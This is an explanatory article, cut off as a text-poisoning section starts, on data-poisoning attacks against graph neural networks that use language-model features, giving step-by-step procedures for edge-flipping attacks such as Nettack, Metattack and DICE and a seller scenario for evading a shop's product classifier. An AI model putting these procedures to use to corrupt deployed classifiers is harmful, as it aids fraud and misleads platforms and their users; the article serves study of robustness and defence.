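# Data poisoning of graph neural networks enhanced by language models: attacks on edges and attacks on text

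## What is an LLM-enhanced graph neural network, and what can an attacker poison?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges. It represents each node by combining the node's own features with those of its neighbours, then uses that representation to predict something, such as the topic of a paper or the category of a product. In an LLM-enhanced GNN, a language model produces each node's features from a text belonging to that node, and the GNN still makes the prediction. Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that the trained model makes mistakes. An LLM-enhanced GNN trains on both edges and texts, so an attacker can tamper with either or both.

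A text-attributed graph is a graph in which every node has a text. The usual example is a citation network, in which each node is a paper, its text is the title and abstract, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Cora, a small benchmark that appears in nearly every study of the subject, has 2,708 papers in seven research areas and 5,429 citation links. Formally, a text-attributed graph is a triple $\mathcal{G}=(\mathcal{V},\mathcal{E},\mathcal{S})$ of nodes, edges and texts. An adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise.

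The task is node classification. A few of the papers are labelled by research area, and the model must label the rest. The labelled share is often small. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) trained on 20 papers per class, which is 140 of the 2,708 papers in Cora. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026), the largest study of data poisoning in these networks, trained on a random 10% of the nodes and tested on 80%.

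### How the network uses edges

Kipf and Welling introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which is still the default. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a matrix with one row per node, and $H^{(0)}=X$ holds the input features. $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from each node to itself, $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the number of links each node has in $\tilde A$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

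For a single paper $i$, the layer takes the vectors of that paper and every paper linked to it, and scales each paper $j$'s vector by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is the link count. It adds the scaled vectors, multiplies the sum by $W^{(l)}$ and applies $\sigma$. A second layer repeats the operation, so each paper also receives information from papers two links away. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the labelled papers.

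Much of a GCN's accuracy comes from the edges. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.559 for a two-layer network that ignores edges and 0.798 for a two-layer GCN. Attackers can also exploit the edges. Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected, so when a paper cites a famous one, each paper's features affect the other's representation. An author can therefore change the representation of somebody else's paper by citing it.

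In a GCN the weight of a neighbour depends only on how many links the two nodes have. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, made the weight something the network learns. Their model, the GAT, gives neighbour $j$ of node $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf a^{T}[W h_i\,\|\,W h_j])\big)}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal N_i}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf a^{T}[W h_i\,\|\,W h_k])\big)}.$$

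The bars concatenate the two nodes' transformed vectors, a learned vector $\mathbf a$ turns the result into a score, and the division makes the weights around each node add up to one. LeakyReLU is a nonlinearity that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Because the weight now depends on features, a GAT can in principle learn to discount a neighbour whose features do not fit the node's own. But it has to learn this from the poisoned graph, so the protection is far from guaranteed.

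GraphSAGE, which Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, proposed, changes a different part of the layer. It first condenses the neighbours into one vector, for instance their mean, and then joins that vector to the node's own without mixing the two:

$$h_v^{k}=\sigma\!\left(W^{k}\cdot[\,h_v^{k-1}\,\|\,h_{\mathcal N(v)}^{k}\,]\right).$$

Some columns of $W^k$ act only on the node's own features and the others only on the neighbourhood's, so training can weight the two differently. A GCN instead adds the node's own vector into the same sum as its neighbours' vectors. GraphSAGE also samples a fixed number of neighbours at random instead of using all of them (25 at one step and 10 at the other in the original experiments), which limits the computation needed on large graphs.

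All three networks do well when linked nodes tend to share a class, a property called homophily. For example, papers on reinforcement learning mostly cite other papers on reinforcement learning. Older methods assumed homophily explicitly, adding a training penalty when linked nodes received different predictions. Kipf and Welling dropped the penalty, arguing that linked nodes need not be similar, but averaging over neighbours brings back much of the assumption.

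A toy case makes the dependence plain. Suppose each paper has a single feature, equal to $+1$ on average in class A and $-1$ on average in class B, with some random noise. Take a paper in class A with $d$ neighbours, all of them in class A. The plain average over the paper and its neighbours is still $+1$ in expectation, while the variance of the noise falls by a factor of $d+1$. That is the benefit of homophily. Now attach $m$ papers from class B. The expected average becomes

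$$\frac{1+d-m}{1+d+m}.$$

With $d=3$, one false link lowers the value to 0.6, and four lower it to zero. A fifth makes it negative, so the paper resembles class B. With $d=30$, five false links lower the value only to 0.72. A real GNN has many features and learned weights, so the arithmetic will not carry over exactly, but it shows why an attacker would link nodes of different classes and why nodes with few links are easier to attack.

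### Where the features come from

Before language models, the rows of $X$ were shallow embeddings, meaning features from word counts or simple word vectors. A bag-of-words vector has one entry per vocabulary word and records which words occur in the text. TF-IDF gives more weight to words that are frequent in the text and rare in others. Word2Vec learns a short vector for each word from the words that appear near it, and the average of these vectors can represent a text. None of these methods adjusts a word's representation to its context, so a word with two meanings has the same representation in both.

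Researchers compare language-model features against shallow embeddings, but the type of shallow embedding varies. Ma and colleagues use bag-of-words features on Cora and on a sample of ogbn-products (a graph of Amazon products that people buy together), TF-IDF on PubMed (papers on diabetes), and Word2Vec on a sample of tape-arxiv23 (computer-science papers from 2023 or later). The choice can affect accuracy considerably. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained a GCN on Cora with 20 labels per class and got 82.0% accuracy with TF-IDF but 74.0% with Word2Vec. The gap was about as wide on PubMed, but only half a point on the much larger ogbn-arxiv, another network of computer-science papers.

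Ma and colleagues distinguish three ways a language model can replace these features, and they call any model or pipeline that does so a feature enhancer. They use the term "LLM-enhanced" broadly, to cover language models with a few hundred million parameters as well as those with billions.

**Explanations.** A large model writes something about the node's text, and a smaller model turns the writing into numbers. If $s_i$ is the text of node $i$ and $p$ a prompt, the features are $x_i=f_{\text{LM}}(f_{\text{LLM}}(p,s_i),s_i)$. The best-known case is TAPE, by He, Bresson and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Explanations*. It works in these steps:

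1. GPT-3.5, a large model from OpenAI, receives the abstract and title of a paper with a question about its category. It returns a ranked list of likely categories and an explanation.
2. Two copies of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model with about 140 million parameters, train on the labelled papers. One copy works from the original text and the other from the explanation. Each then supplies a vector for every paper.
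3. The ranked list becomes a third, short vector.
4. Three GNNs train separately on the three kinds of features, which stay frozen, and the system averages their predictions.

For the 169,343 papers of ogbn-arxiv, He and colleagues put the cost of the GPT-3.5 queries at about 128 dollars and nine hours.

TAPE features thus include a guess at each paper's category, which is sometimes very accurate. On PubMed, GPT-3.5 alone, with no training on the task, picked the right category for 93.4% of the papers, more than any of the GNNs that He and colleagues trained on shallow features. GPT-3.5's training data may have included these papers and their categories, so He and colleagues built tape-arxiv23 from papers that appeared between January and September 2023, well after the model's knowledge cutoff of September 2021. On that dataset, GPT-3.5 alone reached 73.6% accuracy, and TAPE with the best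 GNN reached 84.2%.

KEA, from Chen and colleagues, prompts the large model to list the technical terms in the text with a short description of each, but not to predict the category. An encoder then encodes the descriptions, either together with the original text or separately. Their example is the Hopf-Rinow theorem, which GPT-3.5 described as a result about complete and connected Riemannian manifolds. The description is mathematically wrong because it makes geodesic completeness depend on simple connectedness, which is not part of the theorem. But it still links the paper to the category "Riemannian geometry", which may be enough for a classifier. Chen and colleagues expected KEA to be more stable than TAPE where the large model guesses categories badly, since KEA does not rely on the guess.

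**Embeddings from a large model.** Here the large model itself turns the text into a vector, $x_i=f_{\text{LLM}}(s_i)$, without generating any text first. Ma and colleagues use Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, whose size is not public, and Linq-Embed-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company LinqAlpha. LLaMA-2 is a text generator, whereas the other two are built to produce embeddings. Chen and colleagues found that this difference can matter more than size. On Cora with 20 labels per class, a GCN reached 66.8% with vectors from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, against 82.6% with E5-Large, an embedding model more than twenty times smaller. With 60% of the nodes labelled, the results were nearly equal (89.7% against 90.5%).

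**Embeddings from a smaller model.** The formula is again $x_i=f_{\text{LM}}(s_i)$, but the model is small enough for a research group to fine-tune (train further on the task's labels). Ma and colleagues include E5-Large (Microsoft, 300 million parameters), ModernBert (Answer.AI, 400 million) and SimTeG, a method that fine-tunes E5-Large by adjusting only a small part of its parameters. Fine-tuning helps when labels are plentiful. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a GCN on features from a fine-tuned DeBERTa reached 91.5% on PubMed with 60% of the nodes labelled, better than TF-IDF at 89.2%. With 20 labels per class, it fell to 62.1%, below TF-IDF at 78.9%.

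Ma and colleagues attack 24 victim models, each of which combines one of eight enhancers (TAPE, KEA and the six models just named) with GCN, GAT or GraphSAGE.

Good features change how much a GNN benefits from the edges, even without an attack. He et al. compared a GCN with a multilayer perceptron, a neural network that ignores edges, on the same features. The table gives both models' accuracies in percent.

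| Dataset | Shallow, no edges | Shallow, GCN | TAPE, no edges | TAPE, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 63.9 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 91.2 |
| PubMed | 86.4 | 80.3 | 95.7 | 94.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 53.4 | 71.8 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| ogbn-products (sample) | 53.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| tape-arxiv23 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

With shallow features, the edges add 25 points on Cora and 17 to 18 on ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products. With TAPE features, they add at most 3.4 points, and the perceptron beats the GCN on three of the five datasets. GraphSAGE does better than the GCN on TAPE features, but it leads the perceptron by only about 5 points on Cora and under 3 elsewhere. PubMed and tape-arxiv23 are exceptions, since the edges add little or do harm there even with shallow features.

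LLM-enhanced GNNs differ from GraphLLMs, in which the language model itself predicts a node's class from the node's text and some account of its neighbours. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tests both families. Its GraphLLMs include GraphGPT, a model fine-tuned on prompts that contain neighbours' texts, and LLaGA, which maps graph embeddings into the space in which the language model represents words. Poisoning a GraphLLM's training data corrupts the fine-tuning of the language model that makes the predictions. In an LLM-enhanced GNN with frozen features, training on poisoned data damages the GNN, which is far smaller than the language model.

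### What an attacker can change, and when

Lei and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{A',\,\{s_i'\}}\ \mathrm{Acc}\big(f_\theta(\{s_i'\},A'),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A'-A\|_0\le 2\Delta_{\text{struct}},\quad \sum_i \mathbf 1\{s_i'\neq s_i\}\le\Delta_{\text{text}}.$$

The attacker chooses an altered adjacency matrix $A'$ and altered texts $s_i'$ that make the model $f_\theta$ as inaccurate as possible on the target nodes. The first constraint allows the attacker to add or remove at most $\Delta_{\text{struct}}$ edges (the factor of two appears because an undirected edge fills two cells of the matrix). The second allows changes of any length to at most $\Delta_{\text{text}}$ texts. Changing the edges is called a structural attack, and changing the texts is called a textual attack.

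In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the inputs to a model that has already been trained, so the trained parameters $\theta$ are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the victim trains on the altered data, so $\theta$ depends on $A'$ and $s'$, and the attacker must anticipate how the changes will affect training. Ma and colleagues combine the two when they poison text. They alter texts with methods designed for evasion and leave the language model unchanged, but the GNN trains on the resulting features.

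Attacks can also be targeted or non-targeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify particular nodes, usually by changing edges around them. In a non-targeted attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set.

Most experiments use a gray-box setting, in which the attacker knows the whole graph, all the texts and some of the labels, but not the architecture or parameters of the victim model. The attacker therefore usually develops the attack on a surrogate, a model of their own, and hopes that it also works on the victim. Lei and colleagues use a GCN with bag-of-words features as the surrogate for many of their structural attacks. Ma and colleagues justify the setting with the example of citation networks, where links, abstracts and topics are all public but a company may keep its classifier secret. Assuming full knowledge of the graph is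 less realistic elsewhere. They concede that privacy rules often hide friendship links in social networks, and that an attacker who knows only part of the graph is usually weaker, so the assumption makes the test harder for the victim.

The last distinction is whether the test nodes are in the graph during training. In the transductive setting they are, with their features and edges, and only their labels are missing, as when Kipf and Welling trained on Cora. In the inductive setting the model has to classify nodes that were absent from training. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for this, with new Reddit posts among their examples, and Veličković and colleagues tested GATs on protein graphs left out of training. A GCN can work inductively too, according to the survey *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020), although its learned filters may depend heavily on the graph it trained on.

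In transductive edge poisoning, the victim uses the same adjacency matrix in the GCN formula to train the weights and then to classify the test nodes. A false edge therefore distorts the averages from which the network learns its weights. If the edge touches a test node or one of that node's neighbours, it also distorts the average from which the network classifies that node. The resulting drop in accuracy combines both effects, and one would have to run the poisoned model on the clean graph to separate them.

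Ma and colleagues' text poisoning is milder in this respect because it alters only the texts of training nodes. A test paper keeps its own abstract, and altered text reaches it at prediction time only through links to training papers.

Lei and colleagues argue that poisoning should be studied in transductive learning and evasion in inductive learning. They criticise earlier benchmarks for testing evasion in the transductive setting because this rewards memorising. If the defender has trained on a clean graph that already contains the test nodes, the model can store its predictions for those nodes and repeat them whatever the attacker changes later. The model would then appear robust, but the stored predictions would be no use on new data.

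A seller on a shopping site is a realistic attacker of this kind. In a co-purchase graph like ogbn-products, each node is a product, its text is the product description, and an edge links two products that customers buy together. The seller writes the description and can change it, and can create edges by using a few extra accounts to buy the product along with items from another category. Categories and "bought together" lists are public but the site's classifier is not, which is close to the gray-box setting. The seller might want to move a restricted product into a harmless category or, in the example Ma and colleagues give, have a fraudulent node pass as legitimate. If the site retrains on its latest data, the seller's edges and words end up in the training set. In most structural experiments, the attacker can also remove edges, but this seller cannot delete edges between other people's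 products.

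## How do structural attacks choose which edges to change?

An attacker who can change only a limited number of edges has to choose which ones, just as a seller who can fake only a few purchases has to choose which products to buy together. This choice is harder in poisoning than in evasion because a false edge also changes what the victim model learns. To know exactly how much damage an edge would do, the attacker would have to add it, train a model on the changed graph and measure the accuracy.

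Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\min_{A'\in\Phi(A)}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A',X)\big).$$

The inner level, on the right, is the victim's training, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the labelled nodes of the changed graph $A'$. In the outer level, the attacker searches $\Phi(A)$, the set of graphs that the budget and other constraints permit, for the graph with the lowest $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$, a loss that falls as the model gets worse. An evasion attack has no inner level.

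The attacker doesn't have the test labels, so this loss needs a substitute. Zügner and Günnemann try two. The first is to maximise the training loss, on the reasoning that a model that cannot fit its training nodes will probably do badly on the others too. The second is self-training, in which the attacker trains a model on the clean graph, treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as true labels, and maximises the loss against those. Self-training had the better average rank in their experiments.

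Attackers cannot test every combination of edge changes to find the best one. Cora's 2,708 nodes form about 3.67 million pairs, and the attacker can flip any of them (add the edge if it is absent, remove it if it is present). Five flips allow about $5.5\times10^{30}$ combinations, each of which would need its own training run. With a budget of 5% of Cora's edges, or 271 flips, the number of combinations has more than 1,200 digits. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) classes the problem as NP-hard, so an efficient exact method probably does not exist. Practical attacks therefore approximate, and differ mostly in which part of the problem they leave out.

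### Nettack

Nettack leaves out the victim's response to the changes. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, designed it to make a GNN misclassify one chosen node. Their surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity between the layers, so the two weight matrices merge into one:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A^2XW\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

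Row $i$ of $\hat A^2$ holds the weight that node $i$ gives to every node within two links of it, and $XW$ holds a score for each node and class. The attacker trains the surrogate once, on the clean graph, and then keeps $W$ fixed. From then on an edge can affect the target only by changing the weights in $\hat A^2$. For a target $v_0$ whose class is $c_{\text{old}}$, the attacker tries to maximise

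$$\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c}-\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}},$$

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. It is negative while the surrogate classifies the target correctly and positive once it does not. (The softmax cancels out of the difference between two log-probabilities, so the formula omits it.)

The search then goes as follows:

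1. List the pairs that the attacker may flip. In a direct attack every pair includes the target, which leaves 2,707 candidates on Cora. In an influencer attack the attacker may only change edges at other nodes, for instance five of the target's neighbours.
2. Discard the pairs whose flip would be too noticeable, by a test described below.
3. For each remaining pair, calculate what $\mathcal L_s$ would be after the flip.
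4. Make the flip with the highest value. The full version of Nettack also considers changes to node features at this point.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then let the victim train on the result.

The third step is exact for the surrogate and takes little compute. Flipping an edge changes only a few entries of row $v_0$ in $\hat A^2$, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry from its old value in constant time. They avoid gradients here because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an edge, but an edge can only change from 0 to 1 or back. When they plotted gradients against the true changes in the loss, the two sometimes had opposite signs. Ma and colleagues call Nettack gradient-based, but it uses gradients to pick features, not edges.

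The search is greedy, so it can miss two flips that would only work together. It also leaves out the inner level by keeping $W$ fixed as the graph changes. For a single target, this matters surprisingly little. Zügner and colleagues retrained a GCN on each poisoned version of Cora-ML, a variant of Cora with 2,810 papers. With feature changes allowed, direct attacks reduced the share of targets classified correctly from 90% to 1%. One likely reason is that the false edges are still attached to the target at prediction time, so they do harm even if they barely affect training. Nettack also remains competitive with newer attacks, with average ranks between about 1.5 and 2.2 in several of the comparisons in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

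### When is a change unnoticeable?

A person can look at an altered image and judge whether it seems normal, but nobody can do that with a graph of thousands of nodes. Zügner and colleagues therefore require the altered graph to keep roughly the same degree distribution, meaning the distribution of the number of links per node. In many real networks it resembles a power law, $p(d)\propto d^{-\alpha}$. They estimate the exponent as

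$$\alpha\approx 1+n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1},$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ links. They fit one exponent to the original graph, one to the altered graph and one to the degrees of both together, and compare the log-likelihoods $\ell$:

$$\Lambda=2\,\big[\ell_{\text{original}}+\ell_{\text{altered}}-\ell_{\text{together}}\big].$$

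If two separate power laws fit much better than a shared one, $\Lambda$ is large and the change is suspicious. Nettack makes a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. Two independent samples from the same power law would fall below that threshold only 5% of the time. The altered graph can do so more easily because it keeps almost every degree of the original, and a few false links among thousands barely change the exponent.

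Zügner and Günnemann apply the same test to Metattack, along with a rule that no node may lose its last edge. They report that the test does not significantly reduce the damage. The test also ignores what the linked papers are about, so a false citation between unrelated fields passes as easily as a plausible one if the degrees match.

### Metattack

Metattack, also written Mettack, is Zügner and Günnemann's attack on accuracy over the whole test set, and it brings the inner level back. They treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting that shapes training from outside, like the learning rate. They then ask how the loss after training would change if that setting changed slightly. With $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$ for the loss against the attacker's guessed labels and $\theta_T$ for the surrogate's weights after $T$ training steps, the answer is the meta-gradient

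$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{self}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{self}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{self}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

The term $\partial\mathcal L_{\text{self}}/\partial A$ is the direct effect of an edge on predictions if the weights stay the same. The product after it is the effect through training. To get $d\theta_T/dA$, the attacker follows the training back step by step. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, each step sets $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$, and so

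$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\eta\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big).$$

The surrogate is nearly the same linearised GCN as in Nettack. The attack runs like this:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use it to guess the labels of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start the surrogate again from random weights and train it on the current graph, for 100 steps in the original experiments.
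3. Calculate the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes by backpropagating through all of those steps.
4. Score each pair as $S(u,v)=(1-2a_{uv})\cdot d\mathcal L_{\text{self}}/da_{uv}$. The factor is $+1$ for an absent edge and $-1$ for an existing one, since removing an edge moves $a_{uv}$ downwards.
5. Flip the permitted pair with the highest score and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

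On Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges, a 5% budget allows 399 flips, each requiring a training run. The attacker also has to keep each run's full history of weights in memory. Zügner and Günnemann offer a less demanding approximation that adds up ordinary gradients over the training steps without backpropagating through them, and they ran it on PubMed, which has roughly 20,000 nodes. Lei and colleagues put Metattack's limit at graphs of about that size.

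Metattack scores edges with gradients, so it estimates the effect of adding or removing a whole edge from the effect of a tiny change to it. Nettack avoids this source of error, and Metattack limits it by recomputing the gradient after every flip. Metattack's gradients also include an estimate of how a flip affects training, which provides most of the attack's strength. Zügner and Günnemann tested a version that left out the effect on training. With 5% of Cora-ML's edges changed, it raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to only 17.2%, while the full attack raised it to 24.5%.

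They also tested whether the damage came from the learned weights or the altered graph. After poisoning 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, they applied weights learned from the clean graph to the poisoned graph, and these still classified over 80% of the nodes correctly. Weights learned from the poisoned graph classified only about half correctly, even on the clean graph. Cleaning the graph after training would therefore not help much against this attack.

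### Why attackers add more edges than they remove

In the earlier toy case without the noise, nodes have a feature of $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. A node of class $+1$ with two neighbours of its own class has a neighbourhood mean of 1, counting the node itself. Adding an edge to a node of the other class lowers the mean to $(3-1)/4=0.5$. If the attacker has one more change to make, adding a second cross-class edge lowers the mean to $(3-2)/5=0.2$, while deleting a same-class edge lowers it only to $(2-1)/3\approx0.33$, so adding does more damage.

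After either change, same-class nodes outnumber the others by one. Adding spreads that surplus of one over five nodes, and deleting spreads it over three. In general, with $s$ nodes of the right class in the neighbourhood (the node itself included) and $m$ of the wrong class, the two options give

$$\text{add: }\ \frac{s-m-1}{s+m+1}\qquad\qquad\text{delete: }\ \frac{s-m-1}{s+m-1}.$$

The numerators are equal, so adding gives the lower mean as long as the numerator is positive. Deleting an edge first leaves the mean at 1 here, because the two remaining nodes are both at $+1$, though with noisy features a smaller neighbourhood would be less reliable. Once the neighbourhood is evenly split, deleting gives the lower mean. With three nodes on each side, adding lowers the mean from 0 to $-0.14$, while deleting lowers it to $-0.2$. The attacker can also make only two deletions, since this node has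 only two true edges.

The Metattack paper reports a pattern that fits. It gives these shares, in percent, of all the changes that Metattack made to Cora-ML:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges removed | 15.3 | 3.9 |
| Edges added | 9.4 | 71.4 |

About 81% of Metattack's changes were additions, and most of those joined nodes of different classes. About 13% of all its changes ran against the attack's usual pattern, adding edges within a class or removing edges between classes. A few of these may come from wrong guesses about the classes of unlabelled nodes, though nobody seems to have checked. The Nettack paper doesn't give a similar breakdown.

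The 81% share of additions may simply reflect how sparse the graph is. Only about 0.2% of the pairs in Cora-ML have an edge, so an attacker has hundreds of times more edges to add than to remove, and the most effective change is more likely to be among the additions. Given that imbalance, 19% is a high share for deletions. In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation by running Metattack on a dense synthetic graph, and it still mostly added edges.

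Li and colleagues also prove, for a simplified graph with two classes and equal degrees, that adding cross-class edges around training nodes shifts those nodes further from the test nodes than deleting same-class edges does. One condition of the theorem is $(2h-1)\,t>\Delta$, where $h$ is the share of each node's edges that stay within its class, $t$ the share of nodes in the training set and $\Delta$ the budget as a share of all edges. Like the positive numerator in the toy example, this condition means that the false edges must not use up the same-class surplus. With 10% of the nodes in training, it fails at any budget of 10% or more, even if $h=1$. Li and colleagues consider the theorem's conditions easy to meet because budgets are usually small, but their own experiments use budgets of up to 20%, so the theorem covers only some of them.

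A more serious gap in the toy example is that it treats all cross-class edges as equal. It predicts that a target with $d$ neighbours, all of its own class, will be misclassified after $d+2$ false links. Zügner and colleagues gave each attack that same budget, but when their baseline linked targets to random nodes of other classes, a GCN still classified 61% of the Cora-ML targets correctly. Cora-ML has seven classes, so the random links were spread across six wrong ones. On PolBlogs, a network of political blogs with only two classes, the same baseline left 36% correct. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that an attacker does better to concentrate the links on one wrong class, as Nettack's objective encourages.

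### DICE, and why location matters

DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", is the simplest way to apply the idea in the toy example. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016) proposed it for people who want to hide their group from community-detection software. They cut some links within the group and use the rest of the budget to add links to outsiders, without needing to know the whole network's structure. In the version in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a parameter $p$ sets the share of the budget used for deletions.

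For node classification, DICE uses classes in place of the group. For each change, the attacker randomly chooses whether to remove a random edge within a class or add a random edge between classes. DICE needs no surrogate model, gradients or training, but it needs the class of every node, including test nodes. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, therefore lists it as a white-box attack. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only some of the labels, but they ran their structural attacks with DeepRobust, so their DICE attack presumably used more labels than their threat model allows.

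DICE is weak even though it uses all the labels. In Zügner and Günnemann's test on Cora-ML, it raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 18.0%, far less than Metattack did with the same number of changes. Both attacks mostly add edges between nodes of different classes and remove edges between nodes of the same class, so this pattern cannot explain the gap. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack's added edges with the original ones on path length, centrality and degree. They found only a slight tendency to connect distant nodes with few edges, and left the gap unexplained.

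Li and colleagues found that Metattack mostly changes edges that involve training nodes. With 10% of Cora's nodes in training and a budget of 10%, it made 505 changes. Sixty were between two training nodes, 442 between a training node and a test node, and only three between two test nodes. DICE, by contrast, spreads its changes over the whole graph.

To extend the toy example, suppose false edges push the neighbourhood means of all training nodes in class $+1$ down to $-0.2$, and those of all training nodes in class $-1$ up to $+0.2$. A classifier trained on these nodes learns that a negative mean indicates class $+1$, so it misclassifies every test node whose edges are unchanged. If the attacker shifts the test nodes in the same way, the reversed rule classifies them correctly. Li and colleagues measure this distribution shift between training and test nodes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,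 a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They compute it between the two sets of neighbourhood means and average it over the classes. A fixed number of false edges shifts a small training set more easily than a large one.

One experiment made Metattack's edges between training and test nodes one-way. The attack did more damage than the original when false information flowed only into training nodes, and much less when it flowed only into test nodes. With 90% of the nodes in training, however, Metattack concentrates on the few test nodes rather than the training nodes. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* treats the uneven spread of changes between labelled and unlabelled nodes as a bias in the meta-gradient. The one-way experiment suggests that this unevenness helps the attacker, at least when few nodes have labels.

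HeuristicAttack applies this lesson to DICE. Li and colleagues designed it for poisoning and for graphs as large as ogbn-arxiv; Lei and colleagues named it and use it for their structural poisoning experiments. In Lei and colleagues' version, the attacker favours edges that involve training nodes and picks nodes with few links more often. The attacker adds an edge with probability 0.5 and otherwise removes one. They also tried higher probabilities, up to always adding, and found 0.5 the most stable. This is some evidence against taking the toy example to mean that an attacker should never delete edges.

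### Attacks for larger graphs and for trained models

Several other attacks appear in the benchmarks. Ma and colleagues use three of them, SGA, NAG-R and PGA, for poisoning.

**SGA** (simplified gradient-based attack) avoids computing gradients for a whole large graph when the attacker wants to fool only one node. A two-layer GCN uses only information within two links of the target, so the attacker can work on that neighbourhood alone. According to Mathpix's *Adversarial Learning on Graph*, the surrogate is a simplified GCN that lets the attacker compute the averaging over neighbours before training.

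**NAG-R** is also a targeted attack on the local neighbourhood. It scores edges with Nesterov momentum, an optimisation technique that carries over part of the previous steps' direction and evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. The attacker then rewires the highest-scoring edges within the budget.

**PGA** is a non-targeted attack that aims to avoid wasting budget on nodes that would take many changes to misclassify. The attacker first selects vulnerable nodes, then finds efficient "anchor" nodes to connect them to, and greedily changes edges among these.

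**PGD** (projected gradient descent) considers all possible edge changes together rather than one at a time. The attacker gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to flip it, adjusts all the numbers by gradient steps, and scales them back whenever they exceed the budget. The attacker then samples which pairs to flip, using the numbers as probabilities. Lei and colleagues use 200 optimisation steps and 20 rounds of sampling. PGD was built for evasion, but *DeepRobust* and *FocusedCleaner* (2022) describe a min-max variant for poisoning, which alternates between changing the edges and retraining the GNN. Li and colleagues also test PGD itself as a poisoning attack. They found that when training nodes make up most of the graph, PGD still attacks them, while Metattack switches to the test nodes.

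**GRBCD and PRBCD** solve PGD's memory problem. The 169,343 nodes of ogbn-arxiv form about 14 billion pairs, too many to store a number for each. In GRBCD (greedy randomised block coordinate descent), the attacker draws a random block of pairs, scores only those by their gradients, flips the best and draws again. Lei and colleagues use blocks of one million pairs, less than 0.01% of the total. PRBCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) combines the random blocks with PGD's adjustable numbers and replaces the least promising pairs in the block as it goes. Both were designed as evasion attacks, and Lei and colleagues use GRBCD only for evasion.

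## How can the text or features of nodes be poisoned?

An attacker who cannot create links can still change a node's text or features. For example, sellers on a shopping site write their own product descriptions, and researchers write the abstracts of their papers. The effect of a change in wording depends on how the victim model turns text into numbers. The earliest attacks assumed the simplest representation, a bag-of-words vector.

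### Flipping words in a word-count vector

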